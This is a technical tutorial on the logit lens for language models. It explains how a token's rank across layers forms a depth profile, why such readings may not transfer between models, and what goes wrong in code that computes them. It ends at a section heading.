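# Logit-lens depth profiles: how the next token's rank changes across a model's layers, and whether the readings carry over to other models

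## What the logit lens is and what a depth profile shows

The logit lens is a technique for inspecting a language model partway through its computation. A language model such as GPT-2 passes text through a stack of layers, then multiplies the final vector by an output matrix to score every word that could come next. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the vector from an earlier layer. Doing this at every layer gives a ranked list of candidate next words at each depth, and a depth profile plots one word's rank against depth. Researchers often read a depth profile as the course of the model's "thinking", in which the answer appears at some layer and the later layers confirm it.

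The logit lens is a technique from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations behind a neural network's behaviour. It is practical because it needs no training and no data beyond a prompt, and it returns words that a person can read. It is harder to say what those words are evidence of, and the answer depends on how the model arrives at a prediction.

### From text to a prediction

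A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Each model splits text in its own way. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which splits "Colosseum" into four tokens.

Nearly all current language models are decoder-only transformers. Such a model first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. In the largest version of GPT-2, this vector has 1,600 entries. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 48 in that model, and each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it received.

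Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth it is simply the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. Write $h_\ell$ for its value after $\ell$ layers, the hidden state at that depth, and $F_\ell$ for what the next layer adds:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

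(The notation doesn't show that attention also reads the hidden states at earlier positions.) Because each layer adds to the stream, its contribution stays until a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this, clearing space by reading information in and writing out its negative. The vector also has the same number of entries at every layer, so any hidden state has the right shape for the operations that normally come at the end.

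There are three of those operations. The final norm (LayerNorm or RMSNorm, depending on the model) rescales the last hidden state to a standard size. The unembedding, a matrix $W_U$, turns the rescaled vector into one score per vocabulary token, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model does this at every position in the text, not only at the end of the prompt, and at each position the target is the token that follows. A depth profile always covers a single position. Most published examples use the last one, where the model has to produce a new token.

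### Stopping the model early

Take a hidden state $h_\ell$ somewhere in the middle. The logits that the model will eventually produce are

$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1} F_k(h_k)\Big)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and the sum holds everything that the remaining layers have yet to add. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, define the logit lens as what is left when that sum is set to zero. With softmax on top, to get probabilities:

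$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

This is the output one would get by deleting every layer after $\ell$ and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The lens is therefore usually said to reveal what the model would predict if computation stopped at that layer, as in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). This describes the arithmetic correctly, but nobody trained the shortened model, and the full model never makes that prediction. In normal running, $h_\ell$ goes to the next layer rather than to the unembedding.

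A toy case with invented numbers shows the gap. Suppose the residual stream has two entries, $(a, b)$, the vocabulary has three tokens, and there is no norm. The unembedding scores *the* as $2a$, *Rome* as $a + b$ and *Paris* as $2b$. After a middle layer, the hidden state is $(3, 1)$. The lens gives logits of 6, 4 and 2, so *the* gets about 87% of the probability and *Paris* about 2%. The remaining layers add $(-2, 3)$, so the final state is $(1, 4)$. The logits are now 2, 5 and 8, and the model outputs *Paris* with 95% probability.

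At the middle layer, the lens ranked *Paris* last of the three tokens. The later layers computed their $(-2, 3)$ from the middle layer's hidden state at this position and the hidden states at earlier positions. The information that led to *Paris* may well have already been in the middle layer's hidden state, in a form that the three scores do not measure.

### Where the method came from

The name comes from *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), a LessWrong post that decoded the layers of GPT-2 in this way and reported that the results made intuitive sense. Other work on the insides of transformers at the time looked mostly at attention, or which earlier tokens a layer draws on. The post proposed looking at the prediction after each layer.

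The post mainly claimed that the intermediate distributions converge gradually on the final one and often come close to it long before the last layer. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then better ones, though in some cases one of these phases was missing. For instance, after "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", but the model later settled on the correct "oregressive". Almost nothing after the embedding looked like the input token. Based on this, nostalgebraist suggested, while marking the idea as more speculative, that GPT mostly "thinks in predictive space", immediately turning inputs into predictions and then refining them.

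The post also included a caveat that later uses of the method have not always kept. The author chose the word "lens" because the method is one way among others of extracting information from the hidden states. The author expected the hidden states to contain other information that scores over tokens would not reveal, so the lens would show only part of what is going on.

A commenter later pointed out that a paper from a few months before the post had used essentially the same technique. In *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a model trained to restore tokens hidden from it in a sentence. They applied its pretrained output layer (a small classifier with one hidden layer of its own, rather than a single matrix) to every layer's hidden states, with no further training and no tokens hidden. For most of the models they tried, this recovered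 more than 80% of the input tokens from the intermediate layers. At layer 8 of the standard model, it recovered the sentence "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements" in full. The results were noticeably worse for the large version of BERT.

The same operation gave the input sentence in BERT and guesses at the next token in GPT-2 because BERT's output layer was trained to predict the token at its own position, while GPT-2's was trained to predict the one after it. The description "the model's current guess at the next token" therefore fits only models trained to predict the next token, and even for those it is an interpretation that has to be checked.

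### Rank and the depth profile

At each layer, the lens produces tens of thousands of scores, too many to read individually. The simplest summary is the top-scoring token, but nostalgebraist considered that reductive and also plotted ranks. A token's rank is its position when all vocabulary tokens are sorted from highest score to lowest, so the top-scoring token has rank 1.

A depth profile lists one token's rank at every layer. Here is an invented one, for a model with five layers and GPT-2's vocabulary:

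| After layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 8,000 | 400 | 12 | 1 | 1 |

By layer 2 this token is already in the top 1% of the vocabulary, and by layer 3 it ranks twelfth. Somebody who looked only at the top guess would miss this rise, because the token doesn't reach first place until layer 4. The top-ranked token doesn't change after that, so the prediction depth is four layers, or 80% of the model's depth.

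What a profile shows depends on which token it follows. The rank plots in *interpreting GPT* follow the token that the model ranks first in its final output, whether or not it is correct, so those profiles always end at 1. A profile of the token that actually came next in the text can end at any rank, perhaps 37 if the model got it wrong. A profile can also follow a token that the model never outputs. In the workshop run by Lincroft and colleagues, a philosophy student wanted to know whether gendered stereotypes show up in the middle of a model. The student gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of word pairs (man and woman, king and queen, actor and actress) that ended with "pilot" and left its partner blank. Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer ranked "co" first, presumably as the start of "copilot".

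It's a suggestive result. The student, sensibly, was not sure how to get from it to any firm conclusion about the model's general behaviour.

### What people want the numbers to tell them

Part of the difficulty is that people use a series like 8,000, 400, 12, 1, 1 to answer quite different questions.

A depth profile is direct evidence of what can be decoded at a given layer. It shows, for example, that a token ranks twelfth when the final norm and the unembedding are applied to the state after layer 3. A good rank means that this particular decoder can recover the information. A poor rank is much weaker evidence that the information is absent, because it may be present in another form. In one of the GPT-2 examples, the model correctly repeated the word "plasma" from earlier in the text, although the word ranked low until the last few layers. The model must have kept some record of the word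 through the layers before that, at that position or an earlier one.

Barez and colleagues caution that decoded tokens represent at most the information that can be recovered from the hidden state, and that the lens does not test what part this information plays in the computation. Lincroft and colleagues add that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model uses may never reach the top of the ranking. Finding out what a model uses requires changing part of its computation and observing the effect.

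The standard way to do this is activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. PatchLens, a browser tool built by Lincroft and colleagues, puts patching and the logit lens side by side, and their opening example shows why both are needed. Without patching, the model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". In a separate run on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer-20 state at the token "Tower". Copying that state into the Colosseum run at the same layer changes the completion to "Paris". The state was enough to change the answer, which its ranks alone could not have established, and the new answer was the token ranked third, not first. This is only one pair of prompts, and researchers normally repeat the test over many layers, positions and pairs before drawing conclusions about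 a model.

Reaching rank 1 at the same relative depth in two models doesn't show that the answer emerges at the same stage of their computations. Suppose a second model has forty layers and the same answer reaches rank 1 at layer 32, which is also 80% of the depth. Each profile comes from a different unembedding, and the ranks are positions in different lists. Belrose and colleagues note that vocabularies run from about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 to over 250,000 in BLOOM, a multilingual model, so rank 400 is a higher relative position in BLOOM than in GPT-2. The answer also may not be a single token in both models. The matching percentages could reflect a real similarity between the two computations, or a coincidence of how each model encodes information in its intermediate layers.

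Here, "transport" means carrying something over from one model to another, which can be a method, a fitted lens or a conclusion. Transporting the method means running the same recipe on a new model, with that model's own norm and unembedding. This can fail. For example, Belrose and colleagues could not get plausible predictions out of BLOOM or the GPT-Neo models with the plain logit lens. Transporting a fitted lens means reusing numbers learned from one model on another. The plain logit lens has no such numbers, but two of its successors, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, first multiply the hidden state by a matrix estimated separately for each layer. Belrose and colleagues fitted a tuned lens on LLaMA 13B and reused its layer maps on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by further training of LLaMA. Transporting a conclusion means taking a finding about one model as a fact about others. Barez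 and colleagues report that the Jacobian lens is most informative between roughly 38% and 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. Looking for readable layers in the same range of a different model transports that conclusion, which would need evidence from the second model even if the lens runs there without trouble.

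## When the output matrix can be applied to an earlier layer

The unembedding can be applied to a hidden state from any layer because the states all have the same size. But training fitted it to final hidden states, so its scores for an earlier state are informative only to the extent that the state resembles a final one.

### What the lens leaves out

Let $U_\ell$ be everything that the layers after $\ell$ add to the stream:

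$$h_L = h_\ell + U_\ell, \qquad U_\ell = \sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1} F_k(h_k)$$

Suppose the final norm is RMSNorm. It divides the state by its root-mean-square size, $r$, and then multiplies each entry by a learned number, the gain. The gain is the same for every input, so one can fold it into the unembedding. Let $v_i$ be token $i$'s row of $W_U$ after this folding. The model's logit for the token, and the lens's, are

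$$z_i = \frac{v_i \cdot (h_\ell + U_\ell)}{r(h_\ell + U_\ell)}, \qquad z_i^{\text{lens}} = \frac{v_i \cdot h_\ell}{r(h_\ell)}$$

The divisor is a single positive number shared by all tokens, so it has no effect on their order. The model ranks token $i$ above token $j$ when

$$(v_i - v_j)\cdot h_\ell + (v_i - v_j)\cdot U_\ell > 0$$

The lens keeps only the first term. It disagrees with the final order when the second term has the opposite sign and is larger. In the earlier example with *the* and *Paris*, the first term was −4 in *Paris*'s disfavour and the second was +10. (LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which folds into the unembedding in the same way, and adds a learned constant at the end. That constant gives each token a fixed bonus, and the size of the divisor then does affect the order.)

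Reading the lens as the model's current guess therefore assumes that the remaining updates are small, or at least don't change the order of the tokens, and that they average out to about zero over many inputs. Belrose and colleagues point out that zero is a somewhat arbitrary replacement for these updates. If the layers learn to add nearly the same vector every time, the network may come to rely on it as a constant, and a state without it is unlike anything the final norm and unembedding received in training.

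The lens also requires every layer to encode information in the same directions. If a middle layer stores "the answer is Paris" along one direction and the final layer stores it along another, the unembedding measures the wrong one. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this problem, called representational drift, as what limits the method. The final norm also has to suit the earlier layer's state, although its gain is fitted to final-layer states.

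These conditions overlap mathematically, because layers remove a constant or change the directions in use by adding to the stream, and $U_\ell$ includes everything they add. They still mean different things for the model. An attention layer that brings in the word "Eiffel" from earlier in the prompt changes what the state contains about the answer. A layer that adds a constant or rotates the state changes only how the state stores what it already contained. A token can rank low before either kind of change, so its rank alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

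### Three models with the same output

In a toy model, the residual stream has two entries and the vocabulary has three tokens, whose rows in the unembedding are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, 0). The final norm is RMSNorm with every gain equal to 1, and the layers themselves do no normalising. Some prompt produces the state (2, 1).

In the plain model, (2, 1) is both the middle state and the final state. The offset model adds (0, 3) in an early block and subtracts it in the last block. The rotating model turns the state by 90 degrees in an early block and turns it back in the last block. The scores below have not yet been divided by $r$.

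| Model | Middle state | Scores of A, B, C | Rank of A in the middle | Final state | Rank of A at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (2, 1) | 2, 1, −2 | 1 | (2, 1) | 1 |
| Offset | (2, 4) | 2, 4, −2 | 2 | (2, 1) | 1 |
| Rotating | (−1, 2) | −1, 2, 1 | 3 | (2, 1) | 1 |

The three models give the same output for every prompt, but their depth profiles differ, so the function a model computes does not determine its profile. The middle states of the plain and rotating models hold the same information, and a person who knew the rotation could undo it. Somebody comparing only the profiles would wrongly conclude that the answer is present by the middle of the plain model but only at the end of the rotating one.

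Changing the length of a state doesn't change the ranks. Without RMSNorm, multiplying (2, 1) by ten multiplies all three scores by ten, so their order stays the same. RMSNorm divides the factor out, so the probabilities stay the same too. This is useful because hidden states can vary a good deal in size from layer to layer.

Adding a constant vector $b$ can change the ranks, because it gives each token its own bonus, $v_i \cdot b$, whatever the input. With $b = (0, 3)$, B gets a bonus of 3 and A and C get nothing. The ranks are guaranteed to stay the same only if every token gets the same bonus, or if the differences between bonuses are too small to close any gap between logits. The length of the original vector matters once a constant is added. For example, (20, 10) plus (0, 3) is (20, 13), and A stays first because the constant is small compared with the rest of the vector.

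Comparing prompts can reveal a constant offset. For a second prompt, the plain model's state is (−2, 1) and C ranks first. The offset model's middle state is (−2, 4), and B ranks first, as it did for the other prompt. If a token ranks high in the middle layers on many unrelated prompts, an offset is probably the cause.

### Why layers might share directions

nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* describes a hypothetical model that performs exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates the vector at each layer before doing anything else. The model would keep all the information, but the lens would return nonsense. The post offers two reasons why trained models don't behave like this.

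One reason the output matrix can be applied to an earlier layer is the residual connection. A layer that outputs zero leaves the state unchanged, so information tends to stay in the same directions unless training moves it. The other reason is weight decay, a penalty during training on the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large change. If the size of a change is proportional to the weights behind it, making a change of size 1 in a single layer incurs a penalty of $1^2 = 1$, while making a tenth of it in each of ten layers incurs a total penalty of $10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.1$.

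Both are arguments about what training should produce, and the post tests neither. nostalgebraist noticed that they fit the results imperfectly. If the states change gradually within one set of directions, early layers should resemble the input and late layers the output, with a slow transition between them. In GPT-2, the resemblance to the input token dropped sharply after the first layer. An addendum measured the divergence from the input instead of the output and found a much smaller jump, but the jump did not disappear.

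*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024), a paper about shrinking models rather than interpreting them, makes the residual argument more exact. It proves that rotating the whole residual stream of an RMSNorm transformer by a single matrix, and adjusting the weights to match, leaves the output unchanged. The proof works because a rotation preserves a vector's length, so rotating before or after RMSNorm gives the same result. *QuaRot* (2024) adds the condition that neighbouring weights must first absorb RMSNorm's gain. LayerNorm must first be converted to RMSNorm because its mean subtraction singles out one direction, the vector of all ones, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

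A rotation of this kind doesn't change any token's rank at any layer, because the unembedding rotates along with the stream.

The problem arises when each layer has a different rotation. To allow for that, Ashkboos and colleagues had to insert an extra matrix into the skip connection, the path that carries the state past each block. An ordinary transformer has no such matrix, so a layer can rotate the state only by computing the difference between the rotated vector and the original, then adding it. In the toy case, the layer must add (−3, 1) to (2, 1), and a different vector to every other state. Real layers also work from a normalised copy of the state, which no longer carries its length, so in general they could only approximate the rotation. A model could still rotate its state from layer to layer, but nothing in the architecture favours this.

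Directions could still change somewhat between layers in practice. Ashkboos and colleagues planned to use one rotation for a whole model, chosen from the directions in which its hidden states vary most. They found that these directions differed from block to block, so they gave each block its own rotation. This is only indirect evidence about the lens, because the directions of greatest variation need not be the ones that separate tokens.

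There have been more direct tests of the idea that residual layers make small, useful changes. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, started from an approximation. If a layer's update $F$ is small, its effect on the loss $\mathcal{L}$ (the error that training reduces) is roughly

$$\mathcal{L}(h + F) \approx \mathcal{L}(h) + F\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}$$

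Training should therefore favour updates that point against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. They checked this on image classifiers and found that the updates pointed against it on average, especially in later blocks. In two of the four networks, the first few blocks made large changes to the state, up to twice its own length, and removing them ruined the accuracy. Most later blocks made small changes, and removing one had little effect. They also attached a classifier after each block in the last stage of the network and saw accuracy rise gradually from block to block. This method is similar to a logit lens for images.

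Belrose and colleagues repeated two of these tests on Pythia 6.9B, an open language model. At every layer, the update pointed against the gradient at least 95% of the time. The alignment was weak, with a cosine of at most 0.05 in size. That is far beyond chance for vectors with more than eight million entries, but even at 0.05, only 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. The result suggests that the layers tend to improve the prediction, but it is much weaker evidence that they all encode information in the same way.

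Deleting layers one at a time gives better evidence on that point. Only the first of Pythia 6.9B's 32 layers was crucial, and removing any other barely raised the loss. If a single layer turned the state by 90 degrees and a later one turned it back, removing either should wreck the output, so Pythia 6.9B probably has no such layer after the first. The test could easily miss gradual change, though. Thirty layers that each turn the state by 3 degrees also add up to 90 degrees, but removing one leaves an error of only 3 degrees.

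None of these experiments isolates the effect of weight decay, which remains an argument.

Even a small update can change the order of the tokens. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) applied the lens to short puzzles about family relationships, in models of up to 14 billion parameters. They cite a 2025 finding by Csordás and colleagues that layers in the second half of a model add much less to the stream than those in the first half. In their own results, words for family relations took up a very large share of the lens's probability from about two-thirds of the depth, so the late states evidently shared the unembedding's directions to a useful extent. But in almost all the models, the probability on these words fell again in the final layers. In Phi-4-Reasoning, the striking case, accuracy on the longest puzzles reached up to 50% at intermediate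 layers but fell to 10% at the output, where the model often predicted a blank made of underscores instead. Curth and colleagues think this may be partly because the model's later training had taught it to expect a different prompt format.

### Constant offsets in trained models

The toy offset has a close counterpart in real models. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few entries in the hidden states of many models are enormous and almost constant. In LLaMA2-7B, two fixed entries become huge in layer 2, stay huge until layer 30 of 32, and then shrink. Over 100 texts, the larger one averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, while the median entry is around 0.2.

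Sun and colleagues then overwrote these values at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%, but setting them to their averages left it at 69%. So the model depends on the presence of these values, even though they carry almost no information about the text.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, report the same pattern in newer models. In Qwen3-4B, the jump happens within layer 7, at the first token of the text. The resulting vector keeps nearly the same direction through the later layers and across inputs.

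These offsets occur at few positions. In some models they appear only at the first token, and in others also at the first full stop or line break, so they usually don't affect a profile taken at the end of a prompt. In Mixtral-8x7B, however, Sun and colleagues also found huge values at words such as "and" and "of", so a prompt that ends with "in the city of" could be affected.

Where such an offset is present, it also interferes with the final norm. In LLaMA2-7B, two of the vector's 4,096 entries have large values, averaging about 2,557 and −1,507. These two alone give a root-mean-square of about 46, so RMSNorm would shrink a typical entry from 0.2 to about 0.004. Unless the gain shrinks these two values, they determine nearly the whole ranking, which is then much the same for any text.

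The gain can also cause problems. Shi and colleagues note that RMSNorm without a gain only rescales a vector, while a gain weights the entries differently and can change the vector's direction. The final norm's gain suits the entries that are large in final states, so it may weight states from the middle of the model wrongly if other entries are large there.

### Drift in Pythia 12B

A huge offset is easy to spot. Slow changes in direction are harder to see, and the main evidence for them comes from covariance matrices. A covariance matrix records, for every pair of entries in the hidden state, how the two vary together over a large sample of text. Belrose and colleagues compared these matrices for every pair of layers in Pythia 12B. Their measure was the Frobenius cosine similarity

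$$\frac{\langle A, B\rangle_F}{\|A\|_F\,\|B\|_F}$$

where $\langle A, B\rangle_F$ multiplies the matching entries of two matrices and adds up the results. The similarity is 1 when one matrix is a positive multiple of the other, so states that merely grow in size do not count as drifting.

Layer 4 introduces two outlier dimensions, which dominated the raw comparison. Suppose, for illustration, that a state has 5,000 uncorrelated entries, each with a variance of 1, and that in the next layer the variance of two of them rises to 10,000. The similarity between the two layers falls from 1 to about 0.025, although the other 4,998 entries have not changed. Two later layers that both have the outliers will score close to 1, almost regardless of what happens to the other entries.

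When Belrose and colleagues removed the two dimensions, the pattern became smoother, and covariances grew steadily less similar as the number of layers between them increased. They also report that the covariance at the final layer often changes sharply from the layers before it. This is a problem for the logit lens, because the final layer's states are the ones the unembedding fits.

We can't tell from the covariance of Pythia 12B whether its two outliers are massive activations, like those in LLaMA2, or outlier features, which are large at many positions. Their sudden arrival in an early layer fits massive activations, and an entry that is huge at a few positions and ordinary at the rest would have a very large variance. But Sun and colleagues distinguish the two kinds. They found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none was in the same dimension as a massive activation.

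Covariance is also an imperfect guide to whether the lens will work. Computing it subtracts the mean, so it would show no drift in the toy model with the offset. Flipping the sign of every entry reverses the toy ranking but leaves the covariance unchanged. Covariance can also change while the ranks hardly move, as when a layer adds a lot of variance along a direction that shifts every token's logit by nearly the same amount.

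Belrose and colleagues also tested decoders fitted to one layer of Pythia 12B on other layers. The loss in accuracy was small between neighbouring layers and tended to be larger between layers with less similar covariances (the rank correlation between loss and similarity was −0.78). Decoders transferred worse from layers with the two outlier dimensions to layers without them than in the opposite direction.

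Gradual drift across layers would explain why the logit lens tends to work best in late layers. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the lens as reading hidden states "as if all layers shared one coordinate system", which works near the output but often fails earlier. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens are meant to correct for this.

Curth and colleagues chose the plain lens, without the correction, because they wanted to know how close a state is to giving the answer directly, rather than what the later layers would compute from it. For that purpose, drift is part of what they are measuring. A rank of 3 for A in the rotating toy model is then correct, because applying the unembedding to (−1, 2) does not yet produce A, even though the state contains everything needed to produce it.

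## How to compute and plot a depth profile

Computing a depth profile takes one run of the model and a few lines of code. But the same model can give quite different curves depending on which token you follow, how you measure its progress and how you average over prompts.

### The procedure

For one prompt, one position `p` and a model with `L` layers, the procedure is:

```
tokens = tokenise(prompt)
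run the model once on tokens and store, at position p:
    h(0)             the embedding
    h(1) ... h(L)    the residual stream after each layer
for l = 0 ... L:
    x       = final_norm(h(l))      # including its learned parameters
    logits  = W_U · x
    rank(l) = 1 + number of tokens whose logit exceeds logits(target)
plot rank(l) against l
```

*LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026) computes the next token's rank by counting the tokens with a higher score. This gives the same rank as sorting the whole vocabulary, except when scores tie. Ties are common in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that rounds scores between 16 and 32 to the nearest 0.125. Converting the state and $W_U$ to 32-bit numbers before multiplying them avoids most ties.

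The prompt should have a single predictable token as its continuation, since Lincroft and colleagues found that the lens works best in that case. One participant in their workshop wanted to see how a model finds a rhyme, but the model completed the first prompt with a more common word that didn't rhyme, so the participant had to rewrite the prompt. Researchers often keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly. That's reasonable as long as they report it, since the profile then describes only the model's successes.

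It is easy to be off by one position, because the state at each token predicts the token after it. In "The capital of France is", the rank of "Paris" is read at "is". In ordinary text the next token is known at every position except the last, so one run over 1,000 tokens gives 999 profiles.

The stored vectors must be the residual stream, which is the running total after each layer, not the separate outputs of the attention or the MLP. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, record all three. Their system stores the states while the model generates text and decodes them together afterwards. For 100 tokens from Llama-3.1-8B, this took 4 seconds, compared with 166 seconds for a version that reran the model for every layer. Storing the states also takes less memory than storing a score for every vocabulary token. They calculate about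 2 GB for 1,500 tokens and 80 layers, with 8,192 entries per state. Scores for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would take more than fifteen times as much.

Including the embedding is optional, but the plot should make clear whether it is included. *interpreting GPT* left it out of the rank plots because it was so different from everything else that it was distracting. If included, the embedding is layer 0, because no layer has acted on it yet.

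The final norm should include its learned parameters, since the gain can change how the tokens rank. The 2020 post describes its activations as taken after LayerNorm but before the learned parameters are applied, so code that applies the whole norm may not reproduce its plots exactly.

### A last state that is already normalised

Many people get the hidden states from Transformers, Hugging Face's model library, which can return them as a list. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the list holds the embedding output and then one state per layer, and some models normalise the last state before returning it. Llama is one of these models. In a copy of Hugging Face's Llama code, the model stores the state that enters each layer, applies the final norm after the last layer, and adds the result to the list. Code in PaddleNLP, another model library, similarly overwrites the last stored state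 with the normalised one.

If the last state in the list is already normalised, code that applies the final norm to every entry will normalise it twice. With RMSNorm, the second division by the state's size doesn't change the ranking, but applying the gain a second time can. Suppose the state is (2, 1), the gain is (1, 1.5), token A scores the first entry and token B the second. After one normalisation, the scores are in the ratio 2 to 1.5, and A ranks first. After two, the ratio is 2 to 2.25, and B ranks first. Every earlier point in the profile is still correct, so the mistake looks like a sudden change in the model's prediction at the last layer.

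One remedy is to skip the norm for the last entry. Another is to attach a hook to each layer, a small function that copies the layer's output as the model runs. The sample code in *Foundation Model Engineering* does this, and all its states come from before the final norm, so the loop can treat them the same way. Counting the states is a useful check with either method, because some custom models put only the final state where the list should be, according to NVIDIA's developer documentation page *nemo_automodel.components.training.model_output_utils*.

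### Which token to follow

The target can be the model's own final top choice, as in the rank plots of *interpreting GPT*. This target exists for every prompt and requires no answer key. It ranks first at the last point of the profile by definition, so the useful information is how early it rises.

Rathi follows the token that actually came next in the text. This helps show when correct information becomes readable and lets us compare profiles of right and wrong predictions. But averaging these profiles mixes how late the token rises with how often the model fails to predict it at all. If the model answers every prompt correctly, the actual next token and the model's final prediction are the same, so either target gives the same profile.

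A third option is a token for a concept that the model might use on the way to its answer, such as "France" at the word "Tower" in the Eiffel Tower prompt. It is safer to choose this token before looking at the results, because a plot of 32 layers and 10 positions has 320 top-ranked tokens, and a few of them will usually fit some explanation of how the model reached its answer. Some tokens also rank high on almost any prompt, so it is safer to plot a comparable token, such as "Germany", beside the chosen one.

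The target can also be the input token at the same position, rather than the next token, to show how well the layers preserve the input. An addendum to *interpreting GPT* found that many input tokens kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, out of about 50,000. In the text where GPT-2 repeats "plasma", the first "plasma" stayed very well ranked at its own position. nostalgebraist suggested that early layers may preserve rare tokens so that later layers can copy them, but this did not explain why "G" and "PT" were less well preserved in another passage.

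### From words to tokens

The same word can be represented by different tokens, so code that computes a depth profile can track the wrong one. In many vocabularies, "Paris" with a space in front and "Paris" without one are separate tokens with separate scores. The model will normally produce the version with the space within a sentence, but it may produce the other at the start of a reply. The simplest way to find the right token is to tokenise the prompt and its answer together and see which token follows the prompt.

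Matching on text is riskier. mlxterp's *Tutorial 1*, which teaches the logit lens with a Python library for inspecting models, includes a function that checks whether the top-ranked token contains the answer, ignoring case. This handles the spaces, but if the answer is "Paris", the function would also accept "comparison".

Longer words need several tokens. One option is to use only prompts whose answers are single tokens, which leaves out many names and technical terms. Another is to follow only the first piece, but a piece such as "co" could begin "copilot", "coffee" or "cooperate". A third is to follow every piece, each at the position just before it, and combine the results. Rathi takes the worst rank among the pieces at each layer, reasoning that the model has resolved a word only when it has resolved the hardest piece. If three pieces have ranks 900, 4 and 1, the word's rank is 900.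 Later pieces are often easy because the earlier ones are already in the model's input, as with "oregressive" after "aut".

For multiple-choice questions, researchers can rank the answer options against each other and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, rank only the four option labels, after checking that each label is one token. Suppose the labels A to D have ranks 700, 900, 1,500 and 3,000 in the full vocabulary. A then ranks first among the options, although 699 other tokens score higher. This measure isolates the choice between answers and has a clear chance level, an average rank of 2.5. However, researchers still need the full-vocabulary ranks to see whether the model is close to producing an answer label at all.

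### Rank, probability, entropy or divergence

Rank is easy to understand and, with RMSNorm, the size of the hidden state does not affect it. But rank doesn't show how far a token leads the others, so a token with 51% of the probability and one with 99% both have rank 1. Probability shows this difference, but a token that climbs from rank 40,000 to rank 50 may have almost no probability at either point, so the curve looks flat until the late layers.

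Two other measures use the whole distribution and need no target token. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

$$H(p_\ell) = -\sum_i p_{\ell,i}\log_2 p_{\ell,i}$$

It is zero when one token has all the probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the distribution at a layer is from the final one, and is zero only when they match:

$$D(p_L \,\|\, p_\ell) = \sum_i p_{L,i}\log_2\frac{p_{L,i}}{p_{\ell,i}}$$

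An invented example with a three-token vocabulary shows how they differ. The probabilities are listed in the order *Paris*, *Rome*, *the*.

| Layer | Probabilities | Rank of *Paris* | Entropy (bits) | KL from final (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 2 | 0.57 | 3.54 |
| 4 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 1 | 1.57 | 0.79 |
| 5 (final) | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 1 | 0.57 | 0 |

Layers 3 and 5 have the same entropy, although the lens gives the wrong city 90% probability at layer 3. Entropy alone therefore can't show whether a prediction is getting closer to the final one. Rank improves only from layer 3 to layer 4, while the KL divergence falls from layer 3 to layer 4 and again from layer 4 to layer 5.

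nostalgebraist preferred KL divergence for comparing distributions as a whole. Belrose and colleagues likewise treat the sequence of distributions as the basic object and call it the prediction trajectory. The divergence isn't symmetric, so a plot has to state which distribution comes first, and a few tokens with tiny probabilities at the early layer can make it enormous. For a question about one particular answer, rank is the more direct measure, preferably with the probability next to it.

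Shortcuts in the code can alter these numbers. Desai and colleagues keep only the highest-scoring tokens at each layer and apply softmax to those alone. If the top five tokens hold 10% of the probability across the full vocabulary and the first holds 4%, this gives the first one 40%. The kept tokens are still in the right order, but the rest have no rank. The plotting exercise in mlxterp's tutorial records the target's raw logit if the target is among the top 100 tokens, and 0 otherwise. A raw logit of 0 has no special meaning.

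### The axes

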